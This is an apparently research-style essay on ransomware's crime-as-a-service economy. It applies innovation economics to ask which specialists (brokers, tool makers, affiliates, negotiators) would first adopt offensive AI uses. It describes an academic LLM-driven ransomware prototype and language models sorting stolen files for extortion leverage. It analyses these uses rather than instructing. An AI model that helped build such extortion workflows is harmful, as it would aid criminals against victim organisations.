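# Who finds new attack uses for AI when the work of attacking is divided among specialists

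## The question and the people who carry out attacks

Offensive AI use means using an AI system to prepare or carry out an attack, fraud or other hostile operation. Most documented cases come from cyberattacks and online fraud, much of which is a trade divided among specialists. Criminals buy stolen passwords, rent attack software and pay others to launder their earnings, in a market that police and researchers call crime-as-a-service. Its best-known product is ransomware, which attackers use to encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Most gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, according to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a survey of online crime by the EU's police agency. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers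 reached record levels*.

When specialists share the work of an attack, it is unclear which of them will discover how AI could help. Suppose a gang has copied two million files from a manufacturer. A language model could sort them overnight, find the documents whose release would hurt the company most and draft a demand around them. The gang's programmer could build this workflow, but earns a fixed monthly wage for maintaining the encryption software. The negotiator, who earns 10% of each ransom, would gain from the workflow but cannot program. If it raised a ransom from $500,000 to $600,000, the negotiator would earn another $10,000 and the programmer would earn nothing extra. Most of the extra money would go to the person who chose the victim and ran the attack, who may not know the workflow is possible. The gang could therefore go years without using AI this way, even though the model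 can do the work and the gang as a whole would profit.

### Capability, first use, profit and spread

People who claim that AI can now run a ransomware attack may mean any of four things. They may mean that a model can do it under test conditions (capability), that an attacker has tried it on a real victim (first use), that such attacks earn more than they cost (profitability), or that other attackers have taken up the method (diffusion). Exploration is the step between capability and first use, in which somebody has to spend time or money to see whether the method works before anyone knows that it is profitable.

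In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), academic researchers built a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack. One full run used 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and cost about $0.70 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5. This is evidence that a model can run such an attack, but only weak evidence that the attack would be profitable, because the $0.70 leaves out money laundering, victims who don't pay and the risk of prison.

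Investigations of real intrusions show that attackers had begun to use AI by 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and describes malicious programs that query a language model while they run. But Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, because the vast majority of successful intrusions still began with ordinary human and organisational failures.

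An attack may come into wide use soon after its discovery, or never. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observed that criminals have never used most truly novel attacks at any scale, and gave the example of Rowhammer, a method of corrupting a computer's memory. But when a trivial flaw in widely used software is published, attackers can hit very large numbers of systems within hours, as they did in 2021 with a flaw in Log4j, a common logging component.

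### A ransomware operation, stage by stage

The work starts with an access broker, who breaks into a network and sells that entry to others. Hollingworth (2025) reported in *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* that Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker who supplied the Yanluowang gang, charged $1,000 in bitcoin up front and generally took 15 to 20% of any ransom. He received about $94,000 and $162,000 from two ransoms that totaled $1.55 million. Other brokers sell to the highest bidder. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 to $439 between 2023 and 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures that The Record cited. A broker who only collects that price has no stake in the rest of the attack and would gain nothing from a better way to negotiate ransoms.

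Tool makers write the ransomware and run the servers, the payment pages and the site where stolen files appear. They usually rent all this out for a share of each ransom. The BlackCat group took 20%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Europol found that Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, leaves its customers 80 to 85%, one of the highest shares on the market. The administrators of Phobos charged a fee for each decryption key and took a portion of the ransoms, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian Ransomware Administrator Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*.

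The programmers inside such a group may see little of that money. US prosecutors allege that the chief administrator of LockBit, for some years the most active ransomware group, paid the developer Rostislav Panev about $10,000 a month between June 2022 and February 2024, more than $230,000 in total. LockBit's members extracted at least $500 million over the group's life, according to the US Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*. If the allegations are right, Panev had the skill to improve the product, but his pay barely depended on whether he did.

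Affiliates are the tool makers' customers. They choose the victims, break in or buy entry, launch the ransomware and keep the largest share of the ransom. The US Department of Justice caught three Americans who rented the BlackCat ransomware in 2023 and extorted about $1.2 million from one victim. They divided their 80% equally or nearly so, which would give each around $320,000. That money was a strong incentive, and all three had the skill to act on it because they worked in the cybersecurity industry.

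Many affiliates know much less. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a database that a hacker took from the group's management panel. LockBit's own staff had labelled 62 of its 75 accounts "newbie", though the label may mean new to LockBit rather than unskilled. The data also cover only December 2024 to April 2025, when the group was rebuilding after a police operation and recruiting through a $777 entry-level programme. Even so, the operators of a platform with customers like these have to do most of the technical thinking for them.

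After a gang steals files, a negotiator may take over. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian who worked for the Karakurt group, read through stolen data, advised on threats and bargained with victims, but did not break into any network. The US Department of Justice's *Global ransomware group negotiator involved in $56 million cyberattacks sentenced* puts his commission at 10% of the ransoms he negotiated. DragonForce, a ransomware platform, began selling this work as a service in August 2025. It analyses an affiliate's stolen data and prepares call scripts and letters for the extortion. Europol reports that the fee can exceed 20% of the ransom. That fee gives DragonForce a direct reason to improve the service, whether people or models read the data.

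Launderers are the last specialists involved, and they charge the least. US authorities allege that a service called AudiA6 advertised a fee of up to 5% of the sum laundered (IRS, *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service*, 2026). The UK's National Crime Agency found that two Russian-speaking networks often charged as little as 3%.

These rates come from different gangs, so they do not add up to one budget, but they show roughly who gains most from a larger ransom. The affiliate gains the most, several others take a smaller percentage, and some sell their part for a flat sum. Those on a percentage also risk getting nothing if the victim refuses to pay, and only 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to Chainalysis.

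The full chain is also less common than its fame suggests. Mandiant saw one group hand access to another in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 9% covers investigations of every kind, including espionage. In ransomware cases, an earlier compromise was the most common way in, at 30%. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Brokers now often install the next group's software during the break-in, which suggests that many of these sales are standing partnerships. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, but cautions, in remarks that BeInCrypto quoted, that ransomware gangs are not the only buyers and that many attacks involve no broker.

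Some gangs hardly use the market. Europol describes closed groups such as Cl0p and Play, whose members have probably worked together for years. They write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out the attacks themselves. Such a group is an integrated actor, so it keeps the whole gain from any better method it finds.

### Who has the skill, and who has a reason to use it

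Collier and Clayton, of the universities of Edinburgh and Cambridge, described six groups involved in cybercrime as a whole, not just ransomware, and ordered them roughly by technical skill. They wrote before ChatGPT appeared and mention AI only in passing, so the last column of the table extends their descriptions to AI.

| Group | Skill | Reward | Reason to explore AI in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
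| Vulnerability researchers | Deep knowledge of systems, with time, funding and colleagues | Salaries and publications; secret capabilities for states | Strong reason to discover methods, little reason to rob anyone with them |
| Skilled intruders and state groups | Practical experience of break-ins; new combinations of known exploits | Ransoms, client fees or a state's objectives | Strong: they run long operations and can see where the work is slow |
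| Tool and infrastructure providers | Packaging, automation and upkeep; rarely original code | Sales, rent and shares of ransoms | A new feature may win customers, though a flashy one may do as well as a useful one |
| Entrepreneurs | Business and social skill, little technical knowledge | Profit taken directly from victims | Strong, but they depend on tools that they can use without help |
| Beginners and petty fraudsters | Enough to follow a guide or use a service | Small frauds | Easy access to chatbots, with little ability to build on them |
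| People with non-monetary motives | Varies too widely to rank | Publicity, a political cause or curiosity | A method need not pay, so they may try what others would drop |

Collier and Clayton state that criminals very rarely create genuinely new types of attack. They credit most of these to academics and security professionals, who publish the details, and others to states, which keep them secret. This is an expert judgement supported by examples rather than a count. It also sets a high bar for novelty, and they do see plenty of invention among entrepreneurs, who try out new pitches, scripts and business models until something works.

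Many offensive uses of AI may belong with those humbler inventions. Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen large numbers of potential victims before a human operator takes over. This doesn't require discovering a software flaw, and someone who runs a call centre, knows where its staff lose time and can set up a commercial product may have all the skill needed. The scarce skill therefore differs from one use to the next, so ranking groups by technical skill alone will sometimes identify the wrong one.

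People outside crime explore attacks too. AI laboratories test their own models for hacking ability, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run similar tests. Academics publish prototypes like the one in *Ransomware 3.0*. Companies that hire penetration testers to break into their systems want to know about the newest threats. Mandiant's teams already use AI-related techniques in this work, according to Kutscher. Commercial spyware firms are the most similar to criminal attackers, because customers pay them for methods that work on real targets. Collier and Clayton count an iPhone attack by one such firm, the NSO Group, among the few that deserve the word "sophisticated".

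Most of these people earn a salary or a reputation by showing that an attack is possible, and don't need to profit from the attack itself. They can demonstrate it long before any criminal has a reason to look for it, and when they publish, they spare criminals some of the exploration. Skilled people also turn to crime themselves, as the three BlackCat affiliates did. One of them, Angelo Martino, had worked as a negotiator for ransomware victims and passed their confidential information to the attackers.

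### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that new offensive uses of AI appear first where one actor has both the incentive and the skill, or where a market connects those who have the incentive with those who have the skill. Closed gangs, state groups and professionally trained affiliates have both. A market can make this connection if the builder of a method can charge those who gain from it, as DragonForce does with its extortion service. Europol also finds that ransomware platforms are adding AI functions to attract affiliates.

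If this hypothesis is right, such actors should account for a larger share of early cases than of attackers overall. Programmers on a wage, brokers who charge a flat price and beginners should mostly adopt a use after someone else has shown that it works. If beginners were repeatedly the first to find new uses, with ordinary chatbots and no vendor behind them, that would count against the hypothesis. The evidence will be somewhat biased against the hypothesis whether or not it is true, because careless attackers get caught. Closed groups buy fewer services, and Europol notes that their traces are less likely to turn up in seized or leaked data.

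The rival view is that the organisation of crime hardly matters, because somebody will always find new attack uses once models are capable enough. This view has considerable merit. Google's analysts track more than 5,000 clusters of attacker activity, according to Help Net Security, and a single success among them may be enough. Collier and Clayton, who were not writing about AI, describe how one success can spread. A person who overcomes a technical barrier can usually lower it for everyone else by selling a tool or posting the code. For example, Mirai, a program for taking over insecure devices, became available to far less skilled people when its source code appeared on a forum.

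That mechanism explains how a new use spreads better than how it starts, since someone still has to build the tool and have a reason to. But AI may change who builds it. *Ransomware 3.0* argues that a pipeline run by a language model removes the need for a skilled team and makes small victims worth attacking. One person could then handle every stage and keep the whole ransom. In that case, AI would be producing integrated actors, and both views would predict that new uses are found quickly.

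The two views still differ on timing. If the rival view is right, the delay between capability and first use should depend on how good the models are and how many people try them. The hypothesis implies that two equally difficult uses can have very different delays. The delay should be short when one actor keeps the gain and long when the gain is split among people who cannot easily make a deal.

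## Whether competition or dominance gives attackers more reason to experiment

A closed group such as Cl0p doesn't have to share the gain from a better method, but it already earns money from a method that works. A newcomer has no such income to protect, so it may have more reason to experiment. Economists have argued about the same question for lawful firms since the 1940s. Their answers depend on how much an inventor can win from rivals and how much of the invention others can copy.

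### The debate among economists

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that the trail of progress led "precisely to the doors of the large concerns", as Shapiro (2012) recounts in *Competition and Innovation*. Schumpeter thought large firms could pay for research, and that the prospect of dominating a market for a time made the expense worthwhile. If many small firms could immediately copy an invention, its inventor would earn very little.

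Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded nearly the opposite. He compared how much a monopolist gains from a cheaper production process with how much an inventor gains by charging a competitive industry royalties for it. The monopolist gains less because its new profits largely replace profits it was already making. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

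Suppose an established ransomware group earns 100 from its current method, and an AI method would earn 130 but cost 50 to develop. The group would earn only 30 more by switching, which is less than the development cost, so it wouldn't invest. A newcomer who could take the whole market with the AI method would gain 130, so it would invest. The established group may have better programmers, but that doesn't help if the project isn't worth their time. The replacement effect changes who invests only when development costs between 30 and 130. If AI coding tools cut the cost to 20, both would invest.

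Arrow's monopolist is also unusually safe, because Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent anything. He treated a firm with a temporary lead as closer to a competitive firm, because it cannot keep out newcomers with inventions of their own. Ransomware groups have never been safe from newcomers, because starting a group is cheap. An established group therefore has to consider what it will earn if somebody else develops the AI method first.

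Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed that threat in 1982, in a model that Gilbert (2006) sets out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. A monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever spends more wins it. Suppose the established group would earn 130 if it won the new method, but only 40 if the newcomer won it and entered, and the newcomer would then earn 70. The newcomer would spend up to 70 on the method and the group up to 90, the difference between 130 and 40, so the group invests and keeps the newcomer out. It can outspend the newcomer because one dominant group earns more (130) than two rivals earn together (110).

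The group must also believe that the newcomer is likely enough to come. If it puts the chance at one in ten, it expects to earn 94 without the AI method. Developing the method would gain it only 36, so it still declines. With these figures, it invests only if it thinks the chance is above one in three. According to Gilbert, Jennifer Reinganum made the related point in 1983 that when nobody knows who will make a discovery or when, a monopolist may invest less than its challengers, because it keeps collecting its old profits until one of them succeeds. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) objected that pre-emption also depends on a ban on reselling the patent. If the owner can resell it, whoever is most efficient at developing the technology wins the race.

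Competition can also encourage some firms to innovate and discourage others, as Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation*. In their model, two firms share an industry. Suppose that a firm with a technological lead earns 100 and the firm behind it earns nothing. If two equally advanced firms collude, they might earn 50 each, so a firm gains 50 by catching up and another 50 by pulling ahead. If they compete hard and earn only 10 each, catching up is worth 10 and pulling ahead is worth 90. Competition therefore gives equally advanced firms more reason to pull ahead, but gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up.

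As competition grows, firms spend less time as equals, because one of them soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to follow. The model therefore predicts that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. Innovation peaked where profit margins were about 5%.

Shapiro doubts that the curve is a reliable guide. It has not held up well when researchers account for some industries having more to discover than others. He also complains that growth models often treat more competition as more imitation, even though imitation reduces what an inventor can keep and rivalry increases what the inventor can win.

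Shapiro therefore asks three narrower questions, which let him treat Schumpeter and Arrow as compatible. Can an inventor win profitable business from rivals (contestability)? How much of the invention's value can the inventor keep (appropriability)? And can the inventor bring together everything else the invention needs (synergies)? None of these depends directly on the number of firms, which is useful here because attackers hide and are hard to count.

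### What a better method can win

A lawful firm with a better product takes customers from its rivals. But victims don't choose who extorts them, and there are far more vulnerable organisations than gangs can attack. A newcomer with an AI method might therefore take nothing from an established group, which would go on earning 100 and have no reason to pre-empt anybody.

The newcomer can make money from the old method too, since it can rent ransomware and buy access cheaply, and this weakens its incentive to develop the AI method. If it could earn 90 from the old method, the AI method would add only 40, which is less than the cost of development. Low entry costs therefore let in more people who might experiment, but they also give each of them a proven way to make money without experimenting.

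Gangs compete for affiliates because a platform that loses its affiliates loses its income. Qilin's generous revenue share and DragonForce's extortion service both look like attempts to attract them. Because many platforms offer similar software, they resemble the evenly matched firms in the model by Aghion and colleagues. This rivalry very likely pushes platforms to try new features sooner than closed gangs, which have no affiliates to lose.

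Nobody knows how concentrated the market is. Akira and Qilin accounted for almost half of the cases that the response firm Arete handled in November 2025, but the number of groups it saw rose from 12 to 18 in a month, according to its *Ransomware Trends & Data Insights* (2025). *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, describes a more scattered market in the second quarter of 2026. One-person and very small operations made up 17% of Coveware's cases, and no named group exceeded 12%. Both firms count only their own clients' cases.

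Size matters in another way, which a formula in Shapiro makes clear. Let X₀ be the number of attacks a group would carry out without the new method and M₀ its profit on each. If the method changes these by ΔX and ΔM, the group's total gain is:

X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX

Suppose that an AI workflow costs $100,000 to build and adds $5,000 to the profit on each attack. A group that carries out 200 attacks a year gains $1 million, while a lone operator who carries out five gains $25,000, which is less than the workflow costs. If the workflow instead saves labour, so that the lone operator can carry out 50 attacks rather than five, the extra 45 attacks are worth $900,000 at $20,000 each.

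Large groups should therefore be more interested in getting more from each victim, and small ones in doing without staff. This fits a survey of evidence on lawful firms, cited by Shapiro, which found that larger firms devote more of their research to gradual improvements and better processes. A large group can also try a method on ten victims out of 200 and lose little if it fails. Arrow noticed the same advantage in corporations that run many small research projects at once.

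An established group has more reason to invest if the new method adds to its income rather than replacing it. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse when a firm sells a new product alongside its old one. If a group could earn 60 by selling stolen data while still earning 100 from ransoms, it would gain the full 60, which is more than the development cost of 50.

### What the inventor can keep

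Arrow thought inventors would struggle to keep the value of their ideas even with patents, because using information reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Attackers have the same problem and no patents. Affiliates move between platforms, and a gang cannot sue one who takes its methods to a competitor. If copying leaves the inventor a quarter of the 130, or 32.5, nobody will spend 50 on the AI method, even though attackers as a whole would profit from it.

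Weak protection for inventions also changes who has the stronger incentive to invent. Arrow's result assumes that the inventor has exclusive rights. Gilbert finds that without those rights, the advantage usually passes to large firms, because they can use an invention widely in their own business without licensing it. This is a good reason to side with Schumpeter about attackers. An exception is a market in which a second inventor would set off a price war and earn nothing, since that prospect protects the first inventor. Gangs don't compete for victims on price, so they get much less of this protection.

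Some attack uses of AI should be easier to keep secret than others. Malicious software that queries a language model from a victim's network leaves traces for investigators to find. A model that sorts stolen files on the attacker's own computer leaves much less evidence, perhaps only a better-informed ransom demand, although anyone with a similar model may independently think of using it this way.

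An attack may stop working for everyone once defenders understand it. Lawful inventors rarely face this problem, because a method such as a cheaper way to make steel still works after every competitor has copied it. The inventor of an attack therefore has little time to recover the cost, and good reason to hit as many victims as possible at once. Cl0p took data relating to more than a thousand victims through a single flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Methods that rely on persuasion or on reading stolen data probably last longer, because no software update can stop them.

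When police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, they gave its rivals a chance to recruit its affiliates, but they also reminded those rivals that a successful gang may not last long enough to profit from its research. If a newcomer has an even chance of being shut down before the AI method earns anything, its expected income falls from 130 to 65, which leaves only 15 after development costs. Market leadership, which Schumpeter saw as an inventor's reward, is also partly a liability for a gang, because large gangs attract more police attention.

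These calculations leave out state groups, which may value access to a ministry's email more than any ransom. They also treat each gang as a single decision-maker, although its members may divide the gains in ways that give none of them a reason to invest.

### Whether criminals look for better methods at all

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that most criminals do little of this searching. They write that gangs "resemble badly run tech startups as opposed to research labs". In their view, criminals innovate only when it raises profits or restores profits that better security has reduced, and otherwise keep using what works.

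Lyne and MacColl's main evidence is the history of ransomware. It became a major criminal business in the late 2010s with techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. The important changes were commercial. Gangs moved from individuals to organisations that could afford larger ransoms, collected payment in cryptocurrency and built brands that victims would trust enough to pay. Lyne and MacColl therefore expect AI to improve parts of this business before it changes the business as a whole.

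They also doubt that AI tools for finding software flaws will make much difference to ransomware, because gangs already have enough victims. Cl0p seems to have struggled to manage its many victims after the MOVEit attack. The falling price of network access also supports this view. They see more scope for AI in working through stolen data, which gangs often lack the time, knowledge or English to read.

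Part of the argument is true almost by definition, since anyone who works for profit innovates to earn more. The more interesting claim is that criminals ignore profitable improvements while their old methods still pay. Arrow's group declines the AI method because a gain of 30 doesn't cover a cost of 50. The gangs that RUSI describes might decline it even if it cost only 10. It is hard to tell from history whether they do, because there is no record of what untried methods would have earned.

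### Whether falling ransom payments supply the pressure

If criminals innovate when profits fall, they should have had reason to do so by now. Veeam, the parent company of Coveware, says the yearly average share of Coveware's clients who paid a ransom fell from 77% to 24% over seven years. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026. Among victims whose data the attackers had stolen but not encrypted, only 15% paid.

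Chainalysis found similar pressure on earnings across the market. Total payments fell by 8% in 2025, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. That is about 39% less money per claimed attack, though gangs may exaggerate the number of attacks.

Other figures are more favourable to attackers. In a survey of organisations hit by ransomware, Sophos (2026) found that 48% of those whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, close to the four-year average. The difference may partly reflect who hires Coveware, and the survey figure excludes victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted. Encryption still seems to give attackers considerable leverage.

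The size of payments varies even more. The average payment Coveware reported was about $377,000 in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026. The median in the later quarter was $150,000, half that of the previous quarter. Multiplying the average payment by the share of victims who paid gives attackers roughly $357,000 per case, up from $157,000 the quarter before. A few very large payments produced most of that increase, so a typical gang could be under pressure while a handful did extremely well.

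Falling payments can make AI more or less attractive to an established group, depending on how much they also reduce the AI method's income. Suppose the old method earns 100 and the AI method would earn 130, so switching gains the group 30. If the old method's income drops to 60 while the AI method still earns 130, the gain rises to 70 and the group invests. But if victims become equally unwilling to pay under both methods, the AI method's income falls to 78. The gain is then only 18, so the group has less reason to invest than before.

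One reason victims refuse to pay, according to Coveware, is that they increasingly doubt what a payment will buy. Police found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market-intelligence company, and reportedly received a ransom to delete it, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples. A language model can find the most damaging document in a stolen archive, but it can't make a gang's promise to delete that document more believable. Selling the data to other criminals doesn't require the victim's trust. RUSI reports that Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace for data stolen in ransomware attacks, opened in March 2026.

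Some attackers have responded to the pressure without needing AI. According to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), Akira exploited a vulnerability to attack mid-sized companies in record numbers in July and August 2025. It demanded less from each company but persuaded an above-average share to pay. Silent Ransom, the group behind many of the largest payments in 2026, targeted law firms with especially sensitive files. Its members posed as IT support on calls to employees, and some walked into offices and persuaded people to let them use computers. Both responses fit the view that criminals change their choice of victim or their sales technique before their technology.

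Lyne and MacColl also cite evidence of the AI use they expect. The security company GuidePoint reported that FulcrumSec, a group that mainly steals data and threatens to publish it, used a language model to search a victim's files for leverage in negotiations. Arete had not seen FulcrumSec before November 2025, so it may be the kind of newcomer that, on Arrow's argument, has more reason to experiment. It also works in the part of the trade where victims are least willing to pay. The median ransom rose from $12,738 to $59,556 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, and Chainalysis suggests that analysis of stolen data may have contributed. But nobody has shown how much of that analysis used AI, and DragonForce, which sells such analysis as a service, is an established platform rather than a newcomer.

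## How splitting the work changes who pays for new methods and who profits

A ransomware operation may never build an AI method that would pay for itself, because the person able to build it may receive only a small part of the extra profit. Yet some lawful industries do well when some firms invent and others use the inventions, an arrangement economists call the division of inventive labour. It depends on contracts, trust and some way to stop copying, all of which are scarce among criminals.

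### What specialists gain and lose by working together

Specialists get better at their work because they practise it constantly and have more reason to study it. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, give the example of surgeons, who operate better than doctors who only occasionally perform surgery. But each specialist who joins a team makes the team harder to run. Members with smaller shares of the income have more reason to shirk, misunderstandings become more likely, and people with indispensable tasks can demand a larger share.

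In Becker and Murphy's model, the income per member of a team of n specialists is:

y = AHᵞnᶿ − λnᵝ

The first term is what each member produces. It rises with technology (A), general knowledge (H) and the number of specialists, and θ measures how much people gain by concentrating on a narrower task. The second term is the cost of coordination, which grows with the size of the team at a rate set by β. If β is larger than θ, income per member is highest when:

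n* = (θAHᵞ / βλ)^(1/(β − θ))

The best team size rises with knowledge and falls as λ rises. If β exceeds θ by 1, doubling λ halves the best team size.

Becker and Murphy say that trust, enforceable contracts and stable laws help keep coordination costs down. Criminals can't enforce contracts in court, so they should specialise less than lawful firms doing equally complicated work. Mandiant's finding that hand-offs between groups are still uncommon fits this prediction, though many intrusions may be easy enough for one group. Becker and Murphy also say that families can divide work extensively because relatives care about each other and are less inclined to cheat. Long-standing closed gangs such as Cl0p and Play may have a similar advantage.

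Arora and Gambardella (1994), in *The changing technology of technological change*, explain how invention can become a separate trade. Most inventions used to come from trial and error, and what an engineer learned in one setting was often of little use in another. As scientists understood more general principles, inventors could express their results in a form that others could use. A firm could then specialise in producing knowledge and selling it.

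Arora and Gambardella's *The Division of Innovative Labor in Biotechnology* (1995) describes how this worked for new drugs. Scientists and investors founded more than a thousand small biotechnology firms in about a decade, often to exploit a single discovery. A firm like this might produce a promising protein but could rarely afford clinical trials, so it made a deal with a large drug company that could. The drug company usually paid royalties only if the product succeeded.

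An AI workflow made of written instructions and code is general knowledge in this sense, since another gang could use it with few changes. An experienced intruder's sense of when defenders have noticed something is much harder to sell. But knowledge that is easy to pass on is also easy to copy, and gangs don't have the patents that protected the biotechnology firms.

Even with patents, this division of labor has disappointed some economists. Marginal Revolution's *Has the division of labor hindered knowledge integration and productivity growth?* (2019) quotes a paper concluding that start-ups and university licensing offices have not fully replaced the corporate laboratory. Large companies find it easier to combine different kinds of knowledge and apply them to a practical problem. Academic prototypes of AI attacks may be similarly hard to put to use, because someone still has to find victims,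 infrastructure and a way to collect the money.

### Who would pay for an AI workflow

Suppose a ransomware operation earns 100, and an AI workflow would raise this to 160 over the period in which the method works. The access broker receives 10% of the profit, the tool maker 20% and the affiliate 70%. The tool maker employs programmers and could build the workflow for 30, while the affiliate could build it for 60.

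| Who builds it | Share of profit | Gain from the workflow | Cost of building it | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access broker | 10% | 6 | Unable to build it | None |
| Tool maker | 20% | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Affiliate | 70% | 42 | 60 | −18 |
| Integrated actor with programmers | 100% | 60 | 30 | +30 |

The three specialists would together gain 30 if the tool maker built the workflow. But either the tool maker or the affiliate would lose 18 by building it at its own expense, so neither does. An integrated actor with programmers as good as the tool maker's would build it and keep the whole 30. If its programmers were only as good as the affiliate's, it would break even.

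Real contracts may leave the tool maker with even less. In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) traced more than $900 million in likely ransomware payments, mostly through public records of Bitcoin transactions. They found that affiliates tend to keep a higher percentage of larger ransoms. Suppose the tool maker's share falls from 20% to 15% when the profit rises to 160, and the affiliate takes the other 5 percentage points. The tool maker's income then rises by only 4, from 20 to 24, while the affiliate gains 50.

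The example also simplifies what the specialists share. Ransomware groups usually divide the ransom rather than the profit, so an affiliate has to share any increase in the ransom but keeps whatever it saves on its own costs. If an AI workflow saved the affiliate 60 in wages and left the ransom unchanged, the affiliate would keep all 60 and the tool maker would gain nothing directly. Affiliates therefore have a stronger incentive to develop methods that save their own labour than methods that get more money out of victims.

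### Why the specialists may fail to make a deal

The affiliate could pay the tool maker to build the workflow. Any payment between 18 and 42 would leave both better off. With a payment of 25, the tool maker would come out 7 ahead, the affiliate 17 and the broker 6. Unequal shares therefore keep the workflow from being built only if something also prevents such a payment.

Arrow identified one obstacle, which economists now call the information paradox. Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. If the tool maker demonstrates the workflow and the affiliate can then copy it for 5, the affiliate will pay at most 5, but the tool maker needs 18. If the tool maker refuses to show it, the affiliate has to guess what it is worth. Arrow suggested that such a buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past,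 which is bad for anyone selling unusually good information.

A tool maker can partly avoid the paradox by selling results instead of the method. DragonForce's extortion service works this way, since affiliates can judge the call scripts and letters without learning exactly how to produce them. But they have to trust DragonForce with stolen files that it could use or sell without their knowledge.

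Another danger is hold-up, in which one side makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the other side then demands better terms. Suppose the affiliate promises to pay 25, and the tool maker spends 30 on fitting the workflow to that affiliate's way of working. The affiliate can now cut the payment to 5. The tool maker will still hand the workflow over, because the 30 is already spent and it would otherwise lose both the 5 and its 12 from the larger profit. It ends up losing 13, and a tool maker that expects this won't start. If the affiliate pays in advance, the tool maker can take the money and deliver nothing.

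Lawful firms face the same danger but have better remedies. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revision of his 1986 paper, describes how Apple persuaded Canon to help develop a laser printer. Apple agreed to pay for a certain number of Canon's copier engines, so Canon didn't carry all the risk. Either company could have sued if the other had broken the agreement.

Some historians of invention think economists exaggerate these problems. *Inventors, Firms, and the Market for Technology* shows that 19th-century inventors sold many patented inventions to firms they had no other ties with, and that firms learned to assess outside inventions. This is good evidence that buyers can overcome the information paradox. It is much weaker evidence about criminals, who can't rely on patents to stop others from using an idea they have disclosed.

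### Who profits once the method exists

An inventor can also succeed technically but lose most of the profit. The British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business two years after that. According to Teece, the scanner required more training and servicing than hospitals were used to, and EMI couldn't provide enough of either. General Electric could, and it copied the scanner's essential features. Training and servicing are examples of complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from an invention.

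Teece argues that when an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit can go to whoever controls the scarce assets it needs. In ransomware, the sharp fall in the price of network access suggests that access is plentiful, and launderers' low fees suggest they face stiff competition. The affiliates' large share suggests that people who can turn access into a paid ransom are scarcer, although that share also pays for their labour and the risk of arrest. A programmer who invents an AI method but has no victims would therefore probably lose most of the profit to affiliates, as EMI did to General Electric.

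This gives inventors a reason to carry out attacks themselves. Teece recommends that firms own critical, specialised assets when imitation is easy, and buy assets that many suppliers offer. By that rule, an inventor with a new extortion method would buy access and laundering but keep control of the negotiations.

### Why tools with many customers are easier to pay for

The tool maker doesn't need a special deal if enough affiliates can use the same workflow. With five customers like the one in the example, it invests 30 and gains 12 from each, or 60 in total. Three customers would be enough to cover the investment. Splitting the work therefore blocks improvements that suit only one operation much more than those a supplier can sell to many. For example, a tool that translates ransom negotiations could serve almost every affiliate, while a workflow built around one gang's unusual choice of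 victims has only one buyer.

Lawful suppliers respond to the same incentive. In *Specializing in Generality*, Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019) studied American laser makers between 1993 and 2001. Some sold lasers to other manufacturers, while others built them into finished products. During that period, some states adopted a rule that made finished products more expensive to manufacture. As Conti and colleagues had predicted, laser makers in those states became more likely both to develop lasers with many uses and to sell them to other manufacturers if they had no finished-product business and their potential customers were spread fairly evenly across markets. Tool makers that don't carry out attacks are in a similar position and should prefer features that suit many kinds of affiliate.

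Even with many customers, the tool maker doesn't have enough reason to make every worthwhile investment. Its five customers' operations gain 300 from the workflow, but it receives only 60 of this, so it would turn down a version that cost 100. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, reach the same conclusion about technologies with many uses. They predict "too little, too late" innovation by both the maker and the users if the two deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions.

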